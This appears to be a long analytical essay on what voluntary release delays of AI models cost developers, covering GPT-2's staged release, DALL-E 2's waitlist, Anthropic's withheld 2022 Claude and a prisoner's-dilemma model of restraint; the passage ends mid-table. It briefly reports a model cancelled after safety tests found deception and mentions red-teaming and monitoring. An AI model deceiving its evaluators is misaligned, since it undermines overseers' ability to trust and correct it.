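# Holding back finished AI models: what US developers' voluntary delays cost them and what rivals gained

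## What holding back a model means and how its cost can be judged

Release restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit or cancel the release of an AI model that it could have released. The best-known cases since 2019 come from three US companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude. All three build language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Their usual reason for waiting is safety, since a model may help people do harm or behave in ways its makers did not intend. Meanwhile, rivals keep working on similar models, so a developer that waits may lose customers or its lead. That loss is hard to measure, and the first difficulty is establishing when the model was ready.

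### From training to release

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in huge amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it with more training on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, and usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Next, staff test what the model can do and how it might cause harm. In some of these tests, called red-teaming, people or other programs try to make the model behave badly. The developer describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card and releases the model to customers.

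Developers can keep improving a model for months after pretraining, and this later training can change what it is able to do a great deal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) includes figures from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a pretraining loss (a measure of prediction error) near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5.

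Testing has no natural end either, because problems can surface late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides that life into research in sealed-off environments, deployment to the company's own staff, and deployment outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model built for long tasks. They ran into kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025, at CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have it.

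A model can count as "finished" when pretraining ends, when fine-tuning ends or when the safety staff sign off. If those dates fall in January, April and July and the release comes in September, the hold lasts eight, five or two months, depending on the definition. Some of the testing before release is work that any competent developer would do before selling a product, so counting all of it as restraint would overstate the length of the hold.

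### Forms of restraint

The simplest way to hold back a model is to delay it, so that nobody outside the company gets it until a later date. Other ways give outsiders partial access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options from fully closed, where outsiders may not even know that a model exists, to fully open, where anyone can download every component. The options in between are staged release, access through a website, access through a programming interface, and downloadable models.

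Staged release means releasing larger versions of a model, or giving more people access to it, in steps, with time between steps to watch for harm. According to Solaiman, there is no standard interval, and serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staged release also depends on keeping control of the parameters. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, planning to publish the parameters later, but the parameters leaked after 12 days. A developer cannot take back the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so any waiting has to come before release.

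Restricted access gives a model only to chosen organisations or users. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it and cut off their access. Cancellation goes furthest, though even a cancelled model may keep some value. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October launch, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reported that the company still meant to use the same base model for research.

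All of these are choices about who gets a trained model. A development pause, which halts training or starts it late, has different consequences. During a release delay, the developer's engineers can still write software with the model, and the training of its successor goes ahead. A company that releases a model every six months can delay one release by three months and still release the next on time. If it stops all training for three months, every later model will be three months late until the company makes up the time.

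In practice, a pause may cover only some of a developer's training. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune also noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). How much a partial pause delays the whole line of models depends on whether the rest of the work was waiting for the halted run.

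Company safety policies make a similar distinction between release and development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability to customers until safeguards are in place. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development as a separate commitment.

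A developer can use a model internally while delaying its release, and that use has grown more valuable. Amodei told the CFR audience that models in 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph, so a company holding one back then had little internal use for it. By June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that uses its models this much can lose sales by withholding one and still pull ahead technically.

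### What a hold can cost and what it can gain

The obvious cost of holding back a model is lost sales, but losing users may matter more. People learn a product's quirks, store their work in it and build other software on top of it, so a user who settles on a rival's product during a three-month hold may stay for years.

Sales also affect investment. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reported Amodei's estimate that one version of Claude had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Amodei expected 2024's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. A company that must raise such sums needs revenue or a product that impresses investors. If a release delay leaves it short of either, it may have to train its next model later or make it smaller, so the delay acts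 somewhat like a development pause.

A developer's technical lead also shrinks while a model is held back. Amodei told CFR that the cost of producing a given level of capability was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a six-month hold halves what a rival must spend to match the withheld model. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI said its new monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models, and this expense continues after any pause ends.

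Holding back a model can help or hurt a company's staffing and reputation. Some engineers will leave a company that doesn't ship their work, while others leave because they think their company is careless. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and Amodei later said they had not felt that its leadership was taking the technology's safety seriously. Customers may admire a company for holding back a dangerous model, or suspect it of using the delay to advertise how powerful the model is.

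Fewer failures is the easiest possible gain to explain, but it is also the hardest to count. Anthropic has told prospective customers that its approach to safety means fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. This is a sales claim, though a plausible one. Holding back a model that can find flaws in widely used software can also give the software's makers time to repair those flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

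Holding back a model can also earn a developer trust, but that gain depends on the cost. Perrigo reported that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings, because Anthropic had withheld Claude in 2022. Economists would call that a costly signal, an act that is credible evidence of intent because it costs the sender something. If everyone knew that a delay cost a company nothing, it would show very little about the company's priorities.

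### The counterfactual problem

The cost of holding back a model is V(0) − V(d), where V(0) is the developer's position at some later date if it had released the model as early as it could, and V(d) is its position at that date after a delay of length d. Because the developer did delay, V(0) is a counterfactual and has to be estimated.

A company's growth after a delay therefore doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing. A developer's yearly revenue could rise tenfold after a hold, from $100 million to $1 billion, while its market grew from $1 billion to $20 billion, cutting its share from 10% to 5%. Nor would the lost share prove that the delay caused the loss, since the company might have lost it anyway to a competitor with a better product or more computing power.

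The other shortcut is to blame the delay for whatever a rival achieved in the meantime. The rival may already have planned its own launch, and might have won the same customers even if the withheld model had come out earlier. Showing that the delay mattered would require evidence that the rival changed its plans because of it, or that buyers who would have chosen the withheld model took the rival's and stayed with it. Without such evidence, the dates establish only that the rival had an opportunity.

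The held model may also improve during the wait, in which case V(0) is the value of launching a worse product, perhaps one that would have embarrassed its developer in the first week. The harms that a hold prevents leave no record, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a delay succeeded or was pointless.

Developers know more than outsiders about what they gave up, but they have reasons to distort it. Amodei told CFR that delaying the first Claude had "real commercial consequences", after the interviewer raised the suspicion that Anthropic's mission was marketing. In an essay arguing for limits that would also bind their rivals, OpenAI's leaders wrote that a September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. Both statements may well be true, but they also helped the speakers' case, and neither quoted phrase indicates how large the cost was.

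### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei has compared the 2022 decision on Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, two prisoners must each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other, without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. In AI, as Perrigo relayed the argument, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes the responsible ones.

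In an invented example, developers A and B each have a new model and share a market worth 10 units. Each can release now or hold the model for more testing. If both make the same choice, they get 5 units each. If only one releases, it gets all 10. Every untested release also costs each company 2 units, because an accident brings lawsuits, public anger and new rules for the whole industry. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

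| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| **A releases** | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 8 by releasing and 5 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and −2 by holding. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held.

Let *s* be the sales a company takes from its rival by releasing alone, and *h* the harm each company suffers from one untested release. Releasing changes a company's result by *s* − *h*, whatever the rival does. A company therefore does worse by holding back than by releasing when *s* is larger than *h*, as in the table, where *s* is 5 and *h* is 2.

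For *s* to be large, the rival must have a comparable model ready to release, so the usual gap between developers matters. Its product must also be a close substitute, customers must be willing to switch, and it must have the computers to serve them. For *h* to be small, most of the damage must fall on people outside the two companies. If *h* is zero, both firms earn 5 whether both hold or both release, so the dilemma between them disappears and only the public loses.

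Buyers who reward caution reduce *s*. Suppose most customers refuse an untested model, so that releasing alone wins only 1 unit from the rival. A company that releases alone then earns 4, less than the 5 it would earn if both held. A company that holds while its rival releases earns 2, more than the 1 it would earn by releasing too. Each company is now better off holding, whatever its rival does. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will be more averse to risk than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. A developer that sells mainly to banks may therefore lose less by waiting than one that sells a chatbot to the public.

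A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. If both companies already sell everything their data centres can deliver, a company that releases alone can't take on its rival's customers, and the rival goes on selling its older model, so *s* is zero. Releasing then yields 3 against 5 for holding if the rival holds, and 1 against 3 if the rival releases. This result is easily reversed, because a better model can command a higher price and so earn more from the same machines. Once that extra income exceeds *h*, releasing is again the better choice.

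The table also treats the choice as a single event, but developers face it several times a year. In a repeated game, a company can hold back its models as long as its rival does and retaliate if the rival stops. This strategy works badly when customers lost in one round never return, or when neither company can tell whether the other is holding back a model or doesn't have one.

A binding agreement would remove the two cells in which one company releases alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes something of this kind. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing shared capability limits, which would cover development as well as release. One measure OpenAI suggests for those limits is how well a model predicts text. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan objected that the scores cannot be compared because each company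 takes the measurement on its own private code. Kaplan also objected that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers to scale up reinforcement learning.

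## OpenAI's staged releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and DALL-E 2 in 2022

AI researchers had their first big public argument about holding back a finished model over GPT-2. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water.

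OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' parameters. OpenAI called this an experiment and wasn't sure that it was the right decision. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish. The decision is therefore fairly judged by how much time OpenAI gained.

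### GPT-2's four steps

In May 2019 OpenAI, which had refused to release the full GPT-2 model, adopted a staged release. It published a larger version of GPT-2 and shared the two biggest versions with selected partners in AI and security research.

| Release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
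| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

Older accounts give the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, the figures OpenAI first used. In choosing what to release in May 2019, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how strong the demand was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version, which it had first listed as 345 million.

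With the August release, OpenAI reported research by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might, so the result overstates what the model could do unaided. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable detector might need 99.9% or more. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were fake, a detector that was right 95% of the time would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 genuine posts.

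By November the Cornell team had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full one. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for groups including white supremacists and jihadists. Outside such experiments OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding only weakly supports the delay, because OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat and had itself released only the smaller versions to the public. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or hardly anyone may have wanted to misuse such an unreliable text generator.

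### Two graduates and $50,000 of computing

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None had made a full-size model public. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released one.

*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, who had no previous experience in language modelling, tried to replicate GPT-2. They started from the code of Grover, a similar model by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They then rebuilt the unreleased dataset from Reddit links, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar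 to GPT-2's on most test datasets. The team measured this itself, and OpenAI had not answered its questions about how the original tests were run, so the results suggest that the models were comparable but don't prove that they were equal.

The people replicating GPT-2 did not need any secret knowledge. Another account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, criticizes Google's confusing documentation and unhelpful error messages, which are ordinary engineering problems.

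OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months, but a substitute was publicly available after about six. By November other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Six months is therefore a fair estimate of how long the delay was effective, for a model with a published method and a training cost that a small grant could cover. Even that depended on the start-up Hugging Face and Grover's developers, who could have published large models sooner but chose staged releases of their own.

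The effects of withholding the dataset lasted longer. The Brown pair published their substitute, OpenWebText, and people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### The charge that it was all publicity

GPT-2 was a research result, so OpenAI lost no sales by withholding it, but the decision damaged its standing among researchers. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described GPT-2 as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. Many researchers did not believe that reason. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. One day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the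 teaching group fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academic language researchers were hostile, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to win media attention.

The critics had some evidence. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on the condition that they not publish before a set time. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post that The Next Web reprinted, that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher Gardner knew of had. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a proper risk assessment, which left outsiders unable to study the dangers or work on remedies.

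Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to handle far more dangerous work and had no precedents to learn from, so OpenAI was creating one. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected other views. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was useless for a model so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI later partly agreed, and gave better detection as a reason for publishing the full model in November.

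Embargoes are routine, and an organisation can want both caution and attention. OpenAI later brought in outside researchers and published their findings, including results that made its model look dangerous, which counts in its favour. But holding the model back cost OpenAI almost no money, so it could not be a costly signal, and sceptics had little reason to change their minds.

### DALL-E 2's waiting list

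OpenAI staged the release of DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, by limiting the number of users instead of the size of the model. In April 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users and put everyone else on a waiting list. The model ran only on OpenAI's servers, so nobody could copy its parameters.

By 18 May these users had made over 3 million images, as Jang reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared were flagged as possible rule violations, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That is under 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, though the users were a small group who knew that OpenAI was watching.

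OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2, a rate at which admitting a million would have taken 19 years. In June 2022, a free, smaller imitation by an outside developer went viral while DALL-E 2 remained closed to the general public, Tech Brew (2022) reported. By July, millions of people had joined the waitlist, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available in Beta* (2022).

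On 20 July 2022 OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waitlist to a paid beta. OpenAI credited the preview with helping it improve its filters (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The system now refused uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. New users got some free credits and could pay $15 for enough to make about 460 images. In late September OpenAI dropped the waitlist, and anyone could sign up.

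### What rivals did in the same months

Midjourney, a start-up with about ten employees, opened its image generator to everyone in mid-July, days before OpenAI's paid beta. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers in August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The company published the parameters on 22 August, about five weeks after DALL-E 2's paid beta began and five weeks before OpenAI ended the waiting list. Willison, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that Stability AI had released everything. People could run the model at home and use it commercially. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had. The package included a safety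 filter, but users could adjust it.

Google was more cautious than any of them. It announced its image model, Imagen, in May 2022 but kept it private through these months, so Imagen gained no users.

All the user figures come from the companies, and they count different things. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day in late September. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day by 3 November. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, claimed about a million active members that summer on the company's server on the chat service Discord, a count that includes people who never pay. He also said that the company was already profitable, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*, which reported both claims.

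In October, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, claimed that Stable Diffusion had more than 10 million daily users across all channels and that DreamStudio, the company's own website, had more than 1.5 million users, BNN Bloomberg reported. The 10 million figure is the least reliable of the set, because Stability AI could not directly count people running copies on their own computers and Mostaque gave the figure while announcing new investment. DreamStudio is easier to compare with DALL-E 2 because both were hosted services. DreamStudio users had made over 170 million images, The Decoder reported, or roughly 3 million a day since the public release. On that evidence, the two services were of similar size.

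The companies' finances are even harder to compare. OpenAI's announcements contain no sales figures for DALL-E 2. Midjourney's revenue was reportedly $200 million in 2023 (The Decoder) and $300 million by 2024 (Pillay, 2025), but neither figure comes from published accounts. In 2022, investors put $101 million into Stability AI at a valuation of $1 billion, figures that reflect their hopes for the company rather than its revenue. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque had pitched the company as an open alternative to OpenAI and later fell out with those investors.

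### Did the waiting list give the market away?

OpenAI must have lost some early users because of the DALL-E 2 waitlist. Millions of people wanted access and couldn't get it, and the number of users roughly doubled in the five weeks after the waitlist ended. It is less clear whether OpenAI lost them for good. Midjourney's Discord membership reportedly grew from 2 million to 14.8 million in a year, but most of that year fell after DALL-E 2 had opened to everyone, so most of the newcomers could have signed up for DALL-E 2 the same day. An early start may still have helped Midjourney, since its users worked in a shared chat where they could see and learn from each other's pictures, but a ten-week wait cannot by itself explain growth on that scale.

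The waiting list did not create these rivals either. Holz had begun buying graphics cards in bulk in 2021, and Stable Diffusion grew out of its makers' earlier research. The public preview may have encouraged them and their investors more than the waiting list did. OpenAI had warned, in a passage of its DALL-E 2 document reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it.

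DALL-E 2 cost about 3 cents an image. Midjourney charged $10 a month for 200 images or $30 for unlimited use, according to PCWorld, so its unlimited plan was cheaper for anyone making more than about 920 images a month. Stable Diffusion was free to people with the right hardware. Reviewers preferred DALL-E 2 for detail and photorealism and Midjourney for artistic pictures. A customer who wanted Midjourney's style, or a model to modify and run without OpenAI's content rules, would probably have chosen a competitor even if DALL-E 2 had opened to everyone in April.

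Stable Diffusion's gains owed more to its openness and price than to DALL-E 2's waiting list, and Midjourney's owed more to its style and flat-rate pricing. OpenAI might not have been able to serve everyone in April 2022 anyway. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that summer that if ten million people wanted such a service, there would not be enough computers to run it.

Developers still stage releases, but mostly as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, by admitting more users over time. Releasing progressively larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, made sense when it was publishing the parameters, which it did not do for another language model until 2025. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can expand access gradually instead, or limit it to a small group, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

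## Anthropic's unreleased Claude of 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT

While OpenAI was letting people into DALL-E 2 in batches, Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, that hardly anyone outside the company had seen. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but didn't release Claude until 14 March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Amodei says that by waiting, Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI and delayed an arms race by a few months. Both claims depend partly on what people at OpenAI had heard about Claude.

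### How long Anthropic waited

Accounts differ slightly on when Claude was ready. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay Anthropic published the week before Claude's launch, dates the model's training to spring 2022. Singh's retrospective for Open magazine, *Anthropic* (2026), describes a company of about 50 people that had a working chatbot by that summer and was debating on Slack whether to release it. The hold lasted nine and a half months counting from 1 June, or seven and a half counting from 1 August.

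Fear of starting a race can explain only part of that time. After ChatGPT came out, keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race, yet Anthropic took another three and a half months to launch. By then, according to Singh, a handful of partners had been testing Claude for months, including the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic seems to have spent the months after ChatGPT's release on the ordinary work of turning a research model into a product, so the deliberate hold probably lasted between four and six months.

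### Safety research or an arms race

Anthropic has explained the decision in two ways. In *Core views* it said that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. The essay gives two reasons for building such a model: some safety methods work only on large models, and the most serious problems may appear only in very capable ones. Those are reasons to have a frontier model, but not obviously reasons to keep it private, since a company can study a model it also sells and learn from how customers use it. The research explanation makes more sense given how few staff Anthropic had, because fifty people running a popular chatbot would have had little time for anything else.

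Amodei gave the other explanation on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the situation a "one-time overhang" because Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, the public could not, and any release would permanently end that difference.

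Anthropic's 2023 essay already contains traces of the worry Amodei later described, which is evidence against the suspicion that he embellished the story after ChatGPT's success. The essay mentions the decision in a passage about not wanting to speed up AI progress, and says Anthropic tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which a company that only wanted time for research would have had no reason to care about.

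The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different standards of success. A delay meant to give Anthropic time for research worked if the research was useful, whatever OpenAI did, while a delay meant to avoid a race worked only if it slowed other companies down.

### Two weeks in November

OpenAI already had most of what it needed for a chatbot. According to a Reuters investigation that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while cofounder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Managers at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, the company's next large model.

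In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the mood as "We got to ship this in two weeks." Reuters relied on four unnamed people familiar with the events. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes the same rush.

Two weeks was enough to launch ChatGPT because OpenAI did not have to train a new model. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's business customers were already using. OpenAI presented it as a "research preview". Helen Toner, then a member of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

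Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured. But if Altman believed Anthropic was about to release it, he was racing a company that was waiting for someone else to go first. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that is quietly holding back a model from one that is preparing to release it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such wrong guess can end mutual restraint.

Anthropic could have announced that it had a chatbot and would not release it first. But OpenAI would have had to trust a company whose founders had left OpenAI in a dispute over its leadership. Every other developer would also have learned that a good chatbot was possible, which Anthropic wanted to keep quiet.

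### Did the world gain a few months?

When Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months", he was comparing what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude in 2022. The Reuters account also allows a comparison with a world in which nobody at OpenAI heard about Claude. The table gives rough dates, assuming that Claude could have launched in August.

| What Anthropic does | What OpenAI learns | When a chatbot race might begin |
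|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude | Sees the product | August 2022 |
| Withholds Claude, as it did | Hears rumours | 30 November 2022 |
| Withholds Claude | Hears nothing | March 2023 |

Based on these dates, withholding Claude delayed the race by about four months, so Amodei's claim holds up against the alternative he had in mind. But the rumours brought the race forward by about three and a half months, so building Claude may have offset nearly all of that delay. If Anthropic had never built a chatbot, or had kept it completely secret, OpenAI might not have released one until the following spring.

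All three dates are uncertain. OpenAI had only considered a March launch, and might have released Schulman's interface sooner for some other reason. The sources were recalling events more than three years later, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The August date also assumes that Claude would have excited people as much as ChatGPT did. Anthropic was little known in 2022, and if it had sold Claude only to software developers, most people might never have noticed.

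The hold postponed public awareness and the investment that followed it, but it had little effect on the technology itself, because Anthropic kept training models while it waited and OpenAI was already testing GPT-4. The extra months were valuable if someone used them to prepare. Anthropic's researchers could prepare because they had the model, but schools, governments and most other companies didn't know there was anything to prepare for.

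### What OpenAI gained from going first

ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. Within about six weeks of the launch, Microsoft was planning to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to that month's newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI years earlier, so ChatGPT may not have been the only reason for the new investment, but it probably helped.

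Anthropic was doing much worse that winter. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led its $580 million funding round in April 2022, and FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI was about 17 times the size of that round.

Revenue followed a similar pattern at first. Amodei has said Anthropic went from almost no revenue to about $100 million a year during 2023, and to about $1 billion during 2024. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has given annualised revenue of $2 billion for 2023 and $6 billion for 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, but OpenAI's revenue appears to have been about twenty times Anthropic's a year after ChatGPT's launch and about six times Anthropic's a year later.

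### How much of that could Anthropic have had?

In a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo put the cost of holding Claude back in the billions of dollars. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" on Kamath's podcast and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". An estimate in the billions is plausible if an earlier Claude would have won even a modest share of ChatGPT's users and investment, which is a large assumption.

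OpenAI's speed is the best reason to doubt that releasing Claude first would have given Anthropic a lasting lead. OpenAI shipped ChatGPT two weeks after hearing a rumour of a rival chatbot, and could presumably have responded as quickly to an actual release. Anthropic's head start might have lasted less than a month. Anthropic would then have had to serve a sudden crowd of users with about 50 employees and no backer as rich as Microsoft, while competing with a better-known company that had more computing power.

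Even a short head start might have mattered, though. People who tried ChatGPT first often had no reason to try anything else, and OpenAI was the obvious choice for investors looking for the leading chatbot company in early 2023. If Anthropic had held that position for even a few weeks, it might have raised money sooner and on better terms, at a time when FTX's collapse was making Anthropic's finances look shaky. The largest cost of the delay may have been lost investment rather than lost subscriptions.

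Reuters judged that Anthropic "spent about three years catching up to OpenAI", but some of that gap had causes other than the delay. Around late 2024, for example, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Launching a product four to six months earlier would not have led Anthropic to reasoning models before OpenAI.

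### Anthropic's growth since 2025

Anthropic eventually caught up, mainly by selling to businesses. In late 2025 it released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software, and OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its own coding product, Codex. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing by the company's own standards.

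Investors now value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Singh reports that its founders have told investors they would make the 2022 decision again. Amodei had been a little less certain in TIME, when he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

Holding Claude back may still have cost Anthropic a lot. A company with both ChatGPT's users and Claude Code's customers might be worth far more. But an early consumer hit might also have left Anthropic worse off. OpenAI earns much of its revenue from people who pay for ChatGPT, and in 2026 it had to turn its attention back to business software. Anthropic, with no mass audience to serve, had concentrated on business customers all along. If the delay pushed Anthropic toward those customers, its loss in 2023 contributed to its gain in 2026. However, Anthropic might have chosen them anyway, since they suited its reputation for caution.

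The revenue comparison is also in dispute. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the share it passes to the partner. OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. The method affects any claim about which company is larger, but it can't account for growth from $1 billion a year to nearly $17 billion a quarter.

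Holding back Claude does not seem to have left Anthropic short of money for training in the long run. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz.

### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET study of how governments and companies can credibly show what they intend to do with AI. They define a costly signal as one whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial losses if it backed down or broke its word. They describe four mechanisms for such signals, a division that Patell and Guest (2026) trace in *Demonstrating Restraint* to earlier work by Quek.

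| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Suffers if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | Pays from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Keeps paying in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
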